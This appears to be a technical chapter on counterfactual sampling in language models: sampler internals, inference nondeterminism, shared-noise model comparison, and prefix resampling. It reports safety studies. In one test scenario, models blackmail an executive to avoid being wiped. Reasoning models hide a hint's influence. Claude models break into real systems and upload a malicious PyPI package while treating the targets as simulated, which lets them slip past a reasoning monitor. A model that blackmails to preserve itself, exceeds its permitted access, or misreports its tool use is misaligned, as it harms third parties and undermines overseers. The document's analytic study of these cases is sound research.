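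vLLM does not always use that sampler. Its *Environment Variables* (2026) lists a sampler from FlashInfer, a library of fast routines for graphics processors, as the default for top-k and top-p sampling on Nvidia chips that support it. FlashInfer uses rejection sampling, which draws a candidate token, checks whether the cut-offs allow it, and tries again if they don't. According to a comment in vLLM's code, the two samplers' outputs may not match and are guaranteed only to be "statistically equivalent". That is enough for anyone who cares only about the probabilities, but as the three-token example showed, it does not determine the counterfactuals.

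When a user sets a seed, vLLM gives that request its own random number generator. According to a message in vLLM's code, FlashInfer's sampler does not support a separate generator for each request, so vLLM switches back to its own sampler. A user who got an interesting answer from FlashInfer's sampler with top-p sampling and no seed therefore cannot study that sampler by adding a seed. The switch applies to the whole batch of requests that the machine processes together, so one user's seed can also change the sampler for other users.

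The noise a seed produces also depends on the hardware, because vLLM uses different algorithms to generate Gumbel noise on CPUs and GPUs. On one type of AMD chip, all requests in a batch that have no seed or cut-offs share the same noise. An investigator who submitted a hundred copies of a prompt together on such a chip could get the same answer many times and mistake this for a sign that the model is very sure. Redraws are evidence about the output distribution only if their noise is independent.

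Engineers mostly choose between samplers on speed. In a discussion on GitHub, a FlashInfer developer calls Gumbel-max sampling a great idea but objects that it needs far more random numbers than inverse transform. Storing the numbers in advance would not help, because loading them would double the data the routine has to move. vLLM's *Model Runner V2* (2026) announces a rewritten core that the developers plan to make the default. The announcement favours Gumbel-max because it can work directly from the logits, so the program never has to write out the full list of probabilities.

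FlashInfer also offers a mode for reproducible sampling, which uses an inverse-transform sampler, according to the documentation. A company that switched to this mode from a Gumbel-max sampler would therefore also change its model's counterfactuals.

### Why identical runs differ

The causal models of token generation treat the next-token distribution as an exact function of the text. On real servers this is only approximately true, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

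The logits for the same prompt can vary with the number of requests in the batch, which depends on how many people are using the server. Batch size affects which order of addition is fastest, and changing the order changes the rounding. Other users' requests affect the logits only through this rounding, not through their content. A common explanation is instead that graphics processors run thousands of calculations in parallel, and these finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines reject this for the computation that produces the logits, because a server that gets exactly the same set of requests produces exactly the same numbers.

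To measure the effect, Thinking Machines prompted a large open model, Qwen3-235B, with "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace, and 8 with "New York City". When the company switched to batch-invariant arithmetic routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

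The figure of 80 overstates the variation, since answers that differ by a single word count as different, and both birthplaces are correct. Rounding probably matters little for questions about what a model tends to say, but it matters more for long chains of reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the batch size and the number and type of graphics processors can all change a model's answers, and that small rounding differences early on can change the rest of a reasoning model's chain of reasoning and affect its accuracy.

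The same thing can happen at higher temperatures with the noise held fixed. A rounding difference changes the token only when two candidates are almost tied after the noise is added, which is rare. But if it happened once in 10,000 tokens, it would alter about 39 percent of reasoning traces that are 5,000 tokens long, and everything after the altered token could differ. An investigator who changes the prompt, replays the noise and gets a different answer should also replay the original prompt a few times. If that doesn't reproduce the original answer, the change of prompt may not have caused the difference.

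Server load can affect the random numbers as well as the rounding. vLLM's standard sampler draws the noise for all unseeded requests from one shared generator, so the numbers a request gets depend on what the server has already done. By default, FlashInfer's random numbers also depend on a request's position in the batch, even when the seed is the same.

This complicates the intuition about Morgenbesser's coin. If the user had typed "Hi" instead of "Hello", and the message had reached the server a moment earlier, it might have joined a different batch and received different noise. In that case the greeting has a causal influence on the noise, so we can't hold the noise fixed on the grounds that the greeting had no effect on it. This seems to strengthen Beckers's case against the literal interpretation, since people who ask what the model would have said to "Hi" aren't asking about server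 traffic. An operator can avoid the problem by giving each request its own seed and using a sampler whose noise doesn't depend on the request's place in the batch.

By 2026, standard software offered exact replay as an option, but it was not the normal way to run a model. vLLM has a batch-invariant mode, which is off by default and needs a fairly recent Nvidia chip. FlashInfer's reproducible sampling works on only a few types of chip and stops with an error where it can't guarantee the same result. Exact replay is also slower. In a test by Thinking Machines, a small model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with vLLM's default settings and 42 seconds with the better of two batch-invariant versions. Thinking Machines attributed much of the slowdown to unoptimized code. Even with these tools, a different chip or software version may give different numbers, so an operator who wants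 to replay an answer next year has to keep the old setup.

### What users of closed models can replay

Someone who uses a model through a company's website or programming interface can save the prompt and the answer, but asking again gives a fresh draw. They normally can't replay the original draw because they don't know the random number generator's state, the sampler or the batch. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't solve this, even where a company still allows it. Thinking Machines says that nearly all such services still give varying answers, mainly because their load varies.

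Hindsight sampling, which infers noise that could have produced a text, needs the model's logits, which companies rarely provide in full. If an interface returned the whole next-token distribution, users could generate their own noise and pick each token themselves. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that giving two models the same noise requires only these probabilities, and suggest that companies might share them with platforms that compare models. Counterfactuals produced this way would be about the user's sampler, which may not be the one the company uses.

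A developer that logs the seed, the settings and the software version, and runs batch-invariant routines, can find out what the same run would have done with another prompt. So when a model gives one user dangerous instructions, the developer may be able to tell whether a different prompt would have prevented that on that occasion, while outside researchers can only estimate how often each prompt produces such instructions.

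### Comparing models with shared noise

The same technique can hold the noise fixed while the model changes. Suppose two models are identical, and each answers a certain question correctly half the time. With separate noise, each model beats the other in 25 percent of trials, and they tie in the other 50 percent. If they share the noise, they always give the same answer and therefore always tie.

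Corvelo Benz and colleagues use this idea, which they call coupled generation, to compare language models. In practice, it means running both models with the same random seed. Each model still produces each answer with its usual probability, and sharing the seed changes only which pairs of answers the two models give together.

On a benchmark, where each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, the average difference between two models is therefore the same with shared or separate noise. What changes is how much the difference varies from one trial to the next. Let R₁ and R₂ be the two models' scores on a given prompt, U the noise for the first model, and U′ a separate draw of noise. Then

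Var[R₁(U) − R₂(U′)] = Var[R₁(U) − R₂(U)] + 2 Cov[R₁(U), R₂(U)].

The left side is the variance with separate noise, and the first term on the right is the variance with shared noise. If the two models tend to be right on the same draws, the covariance is positive and sharing the noise reduces the variance. For the identical copies, the variance with separate noise is 0.5, the covariance is 0.25, and the variance with shared noise is 0.

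Say the first model is right 50 percent of the time and the second 60 percent, and the only possible answers are one right token and one wrong token. If a stable sampler uses the same noise for both models, the second is right whenever the first is. The difference between their scores is then 1 in 10 percent of trials and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.09. With separate noise the variance is 0.49. The number of trials needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so separate noise requires more than five times as many.

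The reduction in samples was smaller on real benchmarks but still large. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared two small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on the college computer science questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Estimating the difference in their scores to within about 0.034 took 40 percent fewer samples with shared noise. For more closely related models, such as a model and a compressed version of it, the reduction reached 75 percent. When the models were very different, their scores were almost uncorrelated and sharing the noise made no difference.

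These savings are less useful on multiple-choice tests than they appear, because evaluators usually take the model's most likely answer, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who has the probabilities of the one-letter answers can also calculate the expected score without sampling. The method is more useful for written answers, and the researchers found similar results on a set of maths problems and a set of programming tasks.

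In these cases, shared noise leads to the same conclusion with fewer samples. But it can change the win rates when people compare answers in pairs and rank models by how often they win. Suppose model 1 gives the better of two possible answers with probability p, and model 2 gives it with a higher probability q. Under separate noise, model 2 wins with probability q(1 − p) and model 1 wins with probability p(1 − q). With shared noise and a stable sampler, model 2 wins with probability q − p and model 1 never wins. The difference between their win rates is q − p either way, so the two models rank in the same order on a given prompt.

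With three models, the order can change. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts, each with one good and one bad answer. A model's win rate is its average share of wins against the other two.

| Model | Good answer, prompt 1 | Good answer, prompt 2 | Average | Win rate, separate noise | Win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
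| 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 |

Model 3 ranks first and model 1 last with separate noise, but with shared noise model 1 ranks first and model 2 last. These rankings come from exact probabilities, so collecting more samples would not resolve the disagreement. They differ because all three models are right about half the time on the first prompt. With separate noise, model 3 beats model 1 on that prompt 30 percent of the time and loses to it 20 percent of the time. With shared noise, it wins 10 percent of the time and never loses. Model 1 is always right on the second prompt, so it wins there whenever an opponent is wrong, and sharing the noise doesn't reduce those wins.

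Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent advantage in existing rankings may come from the randomness of generation. But the example also depends on giving no credit for ties. If we count each tie as half a win, both methods rank model 1 first, model 3 second and model 2 third, the same order as their average accuracy. The methods agree because answers have only two grades, so a model's wins minus its losses always equal the difference in accuracy. With three or more grades, the result can depend on how the noise pairs the answers, and counting ties differently may not make the methods agree.

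The effect on real models was modest. The researchers ran six Llama models on 500 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, with ten seeds each, and had GPT-4o judge the answers in pairs. The models included an 8-billion-parameter version and three compressed copies of it. Shared noise produced more ties, with the 8-bit copy tying with the original 24 percent more often. With separate noise, the original and this copy had win rates of 38.6 and 38.3 percent, too close to rank. With shared noise, the rates were 36.7 and 35.6 percent, which put the original ahead. The other four models kept their places, so shared noise broke a tie for first place but did not produce a reversal like the one in the example.

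Which win rate is better depends on what we want to know. Someone who asks two chatbots the same question gets answers drawn with separate noise, so the ordinary win rate measures how often they will prefer each one. A developer checking whether compression has damaged a model wants to discount differences that would also appear between two runs of the same model, and shared noise does this well. For longer answers, though, the shared-noise win rate also depends on the sampler, like the earlier count of invented people who would have earned less if their sex had been different.

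Sharing noise also requires both models to use the same vocabulary, because each noise value is assigned to a particular token. Different versions of one model share a vocabulary, but models from different companies often don't. Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest converting such models into ones that write one character at a time, but the conversion is approximate and might change which model does better.

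## Regenerating an answer from part way through

Few researchers have the access needed to replay the original random numbers, so in most studies of what a model might have said, they keep the first part of an answer, the prefix, and have the model generate the rest many times with new random numbers. They use this method, called resampling from a prefix, mainly on reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

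Suppose the model that refused to help with the filing cabinet wrote early in its reasoning, "I can't tell whether the user owns this cabinet." To find out whether that sentence affected its answer, we cut the trace just before the sentence and generate 100 continuations, then cut it just after the sentence and generate 100 more. If 30 percent of the first set comply and 20 percent of the second do, the sentence seems to have lowered the chance of compliance by 10 percentage points.

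But the model often expresses the same doubt again when it rewrites that sentence, so many continuations in the first set still contain it. Suppose 75 percent do, and that 20 percent of those comply, compared with 60 percent of the rest. The overall compliance rate is then 0.75 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60, or 0.30. The rate before a sentence is always an average over everything the model could write next. Comparing doubt with no doubt therefore means comparing 20 percent with 60 percent, not with the overall 30 percent.

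Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, turn these two comparisons into two measures. Let S be the sentence and A the final answer in continuations that keep it. When the model rewrites the text from that point, T is the sentence it writes in place of S, and A′ is the final answer it reaches. Then

resampling importance = D[p(A′) ‖ p(A)],

counterfactual importance = D[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)],

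where T ≉ S means that the two sentences differ in meaning. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are:

D[p ‖ q] = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)),

summed over all final answers a. It is 0 when the distributions are the same. In the cabinet example, the resampling importance is 0.03 and the counterfactual importance is 0.38. To decide which sentences differ in meaning, Bogdan and colleagues use a small model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and they measure how closely two lists align, with 1 as a perfect match. A score below 0.8, the median in their data, counts as different.

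Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) object in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that KL divergence does not show whether a step moved the model towards an answer or away from it, and that it can rise just because probability shifted among irrelevant answers. They instead use the probability of an outcome after the step minus its probability before, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage. In the cabinet example, the advantage is −10 points. The advantage is zero for any step the model was bound to find again, even if the answer logically depends on that step. Du and colleagues accept this because they want to know what a step added to what the model was already likely to do. Counterfactual importance is closer to measuring what depends on the content of the step.

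### Where answers fork

The first large experiments of this kind cut the text at every token. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, had GPT-3.5 write an answer by always taking the most likely token. At each position they took every token with a probability of at least 5 percent, up to ten of them, and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model extracted the final answers. The distribution of answers at position t is

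o(t) = Σ p(w | prefix) · o(t, w),

where o(t, w) is the distribution of answers after token w. Plotting o(t) along the text shows where the outcome becomes settled.

In one trace, the model had to identify an American actress born on a certain date. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common among the continuations until the model wrote "Mia". After that, nearly all the continuations ended in the wrong answer, Mia Sara. In a maths problem, the most common answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by". The share of questions with at least one abrupt change ranged from zero in a coin-flip puzzle to 63 percent in a task that involved joining the last letters of names. Analysing a single answer took about a million tokens, so most tasks had only 30 questions.

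With 30 draws per token, an abrupt change can also be sampling noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two small open models by generating 200 continuations at each position, and 1,000 for two of the questions. Many jumps seen with 20 draws disappeared, but a few sharp forks remained. The differences between repeated estimates shrank almost exactly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of draws, as expected from sampling error. Pooling neighbouring positions between forks made 30 draws about as informative as 100, although it slightly blurred the largest forks. So the forks are real, but the 2024 plots probably make the text between them look more erratic than it is.

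Bogdan and colleagues worked with sentences instead of tokens, and with a reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, instead of GPT-3.5. They ran the model on 1,000 competition maths problems and picked ten that it solved 25 to 75 percent of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences, and they generated 100 continuations per sentence.

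In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. The model began by counting four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20, and the share of continuations reaching the right answer fell for several sentences. The share jumped at the thirteenth sentence, where the model started to convert the number to decimal first. An older method, which interrupts the model at each sentence and makes it answer at once, misses this turning point because the model has not yet done the calculation.

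The two methods also rank kinds of sentences differently. With forced answers, calculations seem to matter most. With counterfactual importance, plans and expressions of uncertainty (such as "Wait…") score higher than calculations, which often follow automatically from a plan. A smaller model showed the same pattern. Ten problems is a small sample, though, and the model could easily have got any of them right or wrong.

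A sentence's wording is a poor guide to how much it will change the chance of the final answer. In one trace that Du and colleagues studied, the model twice suspected an error. The first time, the chance of its eventual answer did not change. The second time, the model named the coordinates of a particular point, and the chance rose from about 52 to 94 percent. When a small Qwen model wrote without its thinking mode, fewer than 2 percent of its steps clearly changed the chance of the final answer by 10 percentage points or more.

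### Removing an idea that comes back

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to study whether the reasons a model gives for an action lead to it. They used a well-known test in which the model plays Alex, an AI system that handles a company's email. The emails reveal that an executive named Kyle will wipe Alex at 5 pm and that he is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose the affair. Their reasoning often includes sentences like "My primary goal is survival", which seems to explain the threat.

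The researchers collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. By the ordinary measure of counterfactual importance, all kinds of sentences seemed to matter about equally. One problem with that measure is that a model can drop an idea at one point and return to it a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure how hard an idea is to remove:

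1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and regenerate the rest.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is similar enough, add one to the count, cut the text there and regenerate again.
4. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough, or after a fixed number of rounds.

The final count is the sentence's resilience. If T(k, j) is the j-th sentence of the k-th regeneration and τ is the threshold for similarity, then

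resilience(S) = the smallest k for which the largest similarity between S and any T(k + 1, j) is at most τ.

The runs from which the idea has gone completely then supply a stricter measure, which Macar and colleagues call counterfactual++ importance:

D[p(A′ | no sentence from the cut onwards is similar to S) ‖ p(A)].

Sentences about self-preservation were the easiest to remove, usually within one to four rounds. Removing them changed the outcome by only about 0.001 to 0.003 in KL divergence, which for two equally likely outcomes would be a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points in probability. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing Kyle about the affair, had larger effects.

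This is good evidence that the blackmail did not depend on the model writing that it wanted to survive, but weaker evidence about whether self-preservation was a motive. The prompt still contains the 5 pm deadline and an instruction for the model to consider what its situation means for its ability to pursue its goals, so the model can respond to the threat without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues likewise call this a null finding, not proof that self-preservation plays no part.

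### Drawn sentences and inserted sentences

In the same scenario, a researcher might want to know whether a moment of doubt would have stopped the blackmail. The researcher could write "Actually, I'm not sure about this" into the trace and let the model continue. This is an off-policy edit, meaning that the model would probably not have written that text at that point. In an on-policy edit, the researcher instead has the model rewrite the sentence many times and keeps a version that happens to express doubt.

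Macar and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy edits using sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns, possible consequences and three similar ideas. Their off-policy edits also included sentences copied from other models and from the same model's other traces. All the off-policy edits had small effects on average. The on-policy edits had larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing entirely.

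Another language model also classified what happened immediately after each insertion. The table shows how often the reasoning continued as if nothing had been inserted and how often the plan changed. In the remaining cases, the reasoning acknowledged the inserted sentence but the plan stayed the same.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored / plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored / plan changed | Maths: ignored / plan changed |
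|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Same model, other trace | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Drawn at that point | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

In the two email scenarios the model ignored its own sentences least often, but in maths it ignored them most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a correction to a calculation depends less on context. A typical sentence sampled from the model, "However, that's speculative", responds to the idea just before it, while the handwritten ones are generic. Part of the advantage of on-policy edits may therefore be that they are more relevant.

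A sentence has the same effect whether the model drew it or an investigator inserted it, so the two kinds of edit differ only in which sentences they add to the text. Language models do react to sentences that fit badly. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that a network's next-token distributions spread out when inserted text deviates from what it was set to write. A model's silence about an insertion doesn't show that it took the text as its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of 14 models on conversations in which researchers had replaced one of the assistant's turns. Some of the models could detect the replacement when asked, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mentioned it unprompted.

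Alternatives drawn from the model show what tends to follow when this model happens to express doubt at this point. An inserted sentence shows how the model responds to a doubt that someone else put there, perhaps one it would never have expressed. We therefore need drawn alternatives to find out which step in the reasoning led to blackmail. A developer who wants to know whether a warning would help needs an insertion, because the warning would also come from outside the model.

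Anthropic used insertions in this second way in a 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts said that there was no internet access, but an error had left it open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, while repeatedly describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic went back to the point where the model was about to commit to this plan, added signs that the internet was real, and resampled. The share of continuations acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share taking actions outside the test environment stayed near 45 percent. The upload by the original route stopped only when Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet, and even then 22 percent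 of continuations looked for a simulated way to do it. Resampling the model's own sentences could not have shown this, because the evidence had to come from the environment.

### Moving the reasoning to another prompt

The prefix can also go into a different prompt. Macar and colleagues did this to study hints that influence a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They ran each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it, and kept 40 questions where the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one trace that ended in the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint.

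Macar and colleagues then cut each trace after every sentence, attached the kept part to the question without the hint, and generated 100 continuations. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices. For example, the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often in hinted traces. The researchers call this nudged reasoning, and contrast it with settling on an answer and then inventing a justification.

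Some of this rise would occur without any hint. The researchers picked traces that ended in B, and in any such trace the chance of B has to get close to 100 percent by the end. The right comparison would be a trace that reached B without the professor's hint. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that the text carries the bias to a new prompt, but not how much of the rise is due to the hint.

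Du and colleagues left the hint in the prompt and got a different result. They gave a small model 100 moral dilemmas, with and without an expert's opinion as the hint. At least one step clearly changed the chance of the final answer in 58 percent of responses without the opinion but only 15 percent of responses with it, often because the answer was almost certain from the start. The two results are compatible because a hint in the prompt can settle the answer whatever the reasoning contains, and the reasoning's influence becomes visible only after someone removes the hint.

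### Replaying conversations with a new model

AI companies have begun to cut real conversations in the same way. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take past ChatGPT conversations, keep everything up to and including one of the user's messages, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. They use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

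Across the releases in the study, when the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right in 84 percent of cases. The forecast rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For GPT-5.4, where the study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming no change from the previous model, because many rates barely moved.

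The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To trace errors of this size, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, so that the model and the prefixes were both right, and compared the result with what users had received. Most of the large errors remained, because the replay system differed from the live product in ways such as how tools behaved. Using conversations written with the older model caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5.

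In any resampling experiment, a continuation shows what the original system might have written only if the temperature, cut-offs, hidden instructions and tools are the same. The state of a file system or a website is often harder to copy than text. In a separate test on coding agents, a language model simulated the results of tool calls, and another model tried to tell real runs from simulated ones. When the simulator had no extra information, the other model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, about what random guessing would give, when the simulator had the original run, the matching code and records of past tool calls, among other aids.

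### When the comparison misleads

Resampling can find a difference only if the outcome can still vary. For this reason, Bogdan and colleagues chose maths problems with mixed results and ignored sentences after the point where more than 98 percent of continuations agreed. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) finds that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning, and that later steps don't change its probability. An effect of zero can also mean that the trace contains the same information twice. If the trace mentions in two places that the cabinet may be stolen, removing one mention may not change the answer, although removing both would.

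The draws should also be independent. A hundred continuations of one prefix usually are, if the software gives each its own noise, but they are all observations of a single situation. Anthropic notes that taking more samples from the same points in a transcript would hardly have made one of its estimates more precise. For example, with 20 traces, 100 continuations each and a correlation of only 0.1 between outcomes from the same trace, the 2,000 continuations give an estimate of the model's overall rate about as precise as one from 2,000/(1 + 99 × 0.1), or 183, independent continuations.

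A judge, usually another language model, also has to decide which answers count as blackmail or compliance. If the judge recognises 90 percent of compliant answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of refusals, a true difference of 20 points will look like 17. That error is tolerable, but it's worse when the edit itself affects the judge. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the PyPI incident because that reasoning described the targets as simulated. If a judge has the same weakness, a sentence about simulation could appear to make a model safer when the model's actions haven't changed. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, which is sensible as long as the judge makes the same mistakes in each condition.

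A subtler problem is that alternatives selected for being different can differ from the original in several ways. In the cabinet example, a quarter of the rewritten sentences express no doubt about the owner. Some of them may say that the user sounds locked out, and others may turn to how the lock works. The 60 percent compliance rate is an average over this mixture, so it cannot be the effect of just leaving out the doubt. If only 5 of the 100 rewrites count as different, the average also rests on 5 draws. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their measure becomes unreliable with fewer than about 10.

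Requiring that an idea never appear in the trace can itself introduce bias. Suppose half of all continuations refuse, 90 percent of refusals mention ownership in their closing lines, 10 percent of compliant answers do the same, and these mentions have no influence on the decision. If we keep only the runs that never mention ownership, 5 refusals and 45 compliant answers remain out of every 100 runs. The compliance rate rises from 50 to 90 percent, which makes it look as if removing the idea changed the decision, when the rise comes entirely from which runs we kept.

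Macar and colleagues' procedure reduces this bias by keeping the text up to the point where the idea returns and regenerating the rest, rather than discarding the whole run. A refusal already under way will therefore usually remain a refusal. The bias also tends to exaggerate effects, so it probably doesn't explain why the self-preservation sentences had such a tiny effect.

### What a hundred draws can show

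Even with a perfect set-up, finding no blackmail in 100 continuations does not show that a model is safe, because it could still blackmail someone in about 3 percent of such situations. A rate of p produces no cases in 100 independent draws with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent only when p reaches 0.0295. Rarer failures are even harder to detect. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a million replayed ones.

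Comparisons between two rates are even less precise. A rate near 50 percent, estimated from 100 draws, has a standard error of 5 points. The difference between two such rates has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points, so they can differ by about 14 points by chance at the usual 95 percent level. With 30 draws each, they can differ by 25 points. We would need well over 800 draws on each side to detect a true difference of 5 points with any confidence. Reusing the same noise on both sides, as in the comparisons of models, could reduce that number.

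KL divergence hides this problem because it can't be negative, so errors don't cancel out when researchers average it over many sentences. Two sets of 100 draws from the same evenly split distribution will have a KL divergence of about 0.01 on average, several times the 0.001 to 0.003 reported for self-preservation. Values that small must come from larger pools of continuations or from nearly unanimous outcomes. If the outcomes were nearly unanimous, the small values would show that the blackmail was hard to prevent by removing any single sentence, as well as that the self-preservation sentences had little effect.

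Long traces add to the risk of false alarms. If we test each of 144 sentences separately at the 5 percent level, about seven will seem important even if none is. Neighbouring results are also linked, because the continuations generated between two sentences serve as the "after" for one and the "before" for the other. If that batch happens to contain unusually many correct answers, the first sentence will look helpful and the second harmful. Du and colleagues generate 50 continuations per step and avoid most of these false alarms by looking for lasting shifts along the whole trace. They count a step only if they are at least 95 percent sure that it changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points, so they miss smaller effects.

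### The run that actually happened

More draws improve all these estimates, but they still only estimate how a model tends to continue from a given prefix, which can differ greatly from what it did on a particular occasion. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into other organisations' systems, realised that they were real, and stopped. When Anthropic resampled the transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the other continuations. Anthropic concludes that the model's stopping "may have been a lucky outcome".

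The other continuations matter more than the actual one for judging the model, but what matters to the organisations it had broken into is that this run stopped.

In the cabinet example, if 20 percent of continuations comply after the sentence about ownership, then a model that has written that much has a one in five chance of complying. We would need the original run's random numbers to say what it would have done without the sentence, unless we accept Beckers's view that the counterfactual is just a fresh draw.

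## Models asked to predict their own answers

Asking a model what it would do is much easier than sampling it hundreds of times, which is slow and, for long tasks, expensive. Suppose that after the model refuses the request, the user asks, "What would you have said if I'd told you the filing cabinet was mine?", and the model replies, "I would have helped you open it." In the earlier example, the model had a 60 percent chance of complying when given that information, so it isn't obvious whether the reply is true.

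### What to check a forecast against

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model forecasts "A". If we check the forecast against the most likely answer, it is right. If we check it against the answer from a single run, it has a 0.5 chance of being right. If we check it against the output distribution, it is incomplete, because it leaves out B and C and doesn't include A's probability.

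Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.5 and gives two other answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2. Even if it predicts its answers using these exact probabilities, it can match at most 50 percent of single draws on average, by always guessing A. If it instead samples its guess from the same distribution, the guess matches the answer with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38 percent. An accuracy of 38 percent therefore doesn't show that the model's estimates of the probabilities are wrong.

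Researchers often avoid this ceiling by setting the temperature to 0 for the answer the model has to predict. The model then has only one possible answer, apart from small numerical differences between runs, so a perfect forecaster would score 100 percent. But the answer at temperature 0 can be unrepresentative. Suppose a model asked to name an animal answers "dog" with probability 0.4, "cat" with 0.3 and "bat" with 0.3, and it has to forecast the second letter of its answer. At temperature 0 its answer is "dog", so the correct forecast is "o". At temperature 1 the second letter is "a" in 60 percent of runs, so the best forecast is "a".

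### Scoring a reported distribution

We can test whether a model can predict the distribution of its own answers by asking it for probabilities and scoring them against sampled answers. If the score is the probability reported for the sampled answer, a model can raise its average score by exaggerating the probability of its most likely answer. The table shows the average scores for three sets of reported probabilities when the true probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

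| Reported probabilities of A, B, C | Probability given to the drawn answer (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 1.26 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | infinite |

The first rule favors the report that A is certain. The other two favor the correct report, and statisticians call such rules proper. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each reported probability and the outcome (1 for the drawn answer, 0 for the others). The logarithmic score is −log q(a), where q(a) is the reported probability of the drawn answer a.

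The correct report still scores 1.03 on the logarithmic rule, because the draws are random. The error is the excess over that score, which is 0.23 for the second report. It equals the KL divergence D[p ‖ q] between the true distribution p and the reported distribution q. Calculating it requires a good estimate of p. With only 20 draws, the estimate of a true probability of 0.5 has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even a perfect report will look somewhat wrong.

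Another method is to ask for a plain forecast many times at temperature 1, and compare how often the model forecasts each answer with how often it gives that answer. If the two frequencies match exactly, the model forecasts A half the time, and each forecast has a 38 percent chance of matching a single draw. A model that always forecasts A fails this test but matches 50 percent of draws. Researchers therefore need to decide before comparing models whether they want forecasts that match the answer frequencies or forecasts that match as many single draws as possible.

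### What the network has to go on

The question "What would you have said to this prompt?" is a different prompt with its own output distribution, and the model's forecast is a sample from that distribution. Nothing in how a language model works guarantees that this distribution is related to the one for the original prompt. A user who got the reply "I would have helped you" might get "I would still have refused" by asking again.

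The network also has no access to the noise that the sampler would have used for the other prompt. The random numbers may not exist yet, or may depend on the state of a generator that the network never receives as input. An investigator could make forecasts and answers match by giving both the same noise, but the match would show only that the two distributions are alike.

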